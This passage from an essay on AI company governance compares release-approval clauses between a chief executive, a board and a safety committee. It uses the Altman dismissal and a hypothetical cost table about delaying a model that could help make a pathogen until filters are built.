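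Under a strict standstill, a chief executive who expects to be dismissed could submit a release request and become almost impossible to remove. The board also needs to be able to replace a chief executive who is bad at the job. A less strict version lets the board do so at any time but doesn't count the successor's consent to the disputed release for 90 days, so the board can't get quick approval by replacing a chief executive who refused. Committee members need the stricter protection, because the company has less reason to replace them urgently.

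Neither version would clearly have prevented Altman's dismissal, because the directors' concerns were about honesty and they could have asked the trustee for an exception. But they would have had to explain their case to someone outside the dispute before acting, and might have discovered how little support they had.

### One dispute under two clauses

In a hypothetical dispute, a company wants to release a model to the public, but the committee refuses because persistent users can get the model to help them make a pathogen. Each day of delay costs the company $2 million.

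Engineers could build a strong filter in ten days. It would cost $15 million, plus $20 million for the delay, or $35 million in all. A weak filter would take two days and cost $1 million, plus $4 million for the delay, but it would stop only the most obvious requests.

Under clause A, the company can't release the model until both the chief executive and the committee consent. Under clause B, it may release the model on day 30 even if the committee still refuses.

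| Day | Clause A: the refusal stands | Clause B: release on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The committee asks for the strong filter | The committee asks for the strong filter; waiting until day 30 would cost $60 million |
| 5 | An outside expert confirms the danger, and the chief executive orders the strong filter | The expert confirms the danger, but the chief executive offers only the weak filter, and the committee refuses |
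| 12 | Engineers are building the strong filter | Waiting until day 30 would cost another $36 million, just more than the strong filter |
| 13 | Engineers are still building it | Waiting would cost another $34 million, just less than the strong filter; the committee accepts the weak one |
| 15 | Release with the strong filter, at a total cost of $45 million | Release with the weak filter, at a total cost of $31 million |
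| 30, if they never agree | No release | Release with no filter, at a total cost of $60 million |

The model comes out on day 15 in both cases, after the same expert has confirmed the same danger, but it has much weaker protection under clause B. The chief executive gains by stalling because the committee's position gets worse every day. From day 13, the company would rather wait than build the strong filter, so the committee has to choose between a weak filter and none. A committee that expected this might accept the weak filter on day 5. It could also threaten to withhold consent until day 30, which would cost the company another $34 million from day 13. But the threat is hard to believe because the model would then come out with no filter.

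Under clause A, stalling only adds to the company's costs, so the chief executive has good reason to build the filter or find better evidence. But the committee could keep adding demands, so it should have to list its conditions on day 0 and add to them later only if new evidence appears.

If the expert finds no danger, however, clause B limits the cost of the committee's mistake to $60 million, while under clause A a stubborn committee could block a safe model indefinitely. A supermajority override from day 30 would handle both cases better than clause B. Eight of ten directors would probably not vote to release a model that an expert had just called dangerous, so the chief executive would still have reason to order the strong filter on day 5. If the expert had cleared the model, the committee would have reason to settle before day 30, because the board might well overrule it.
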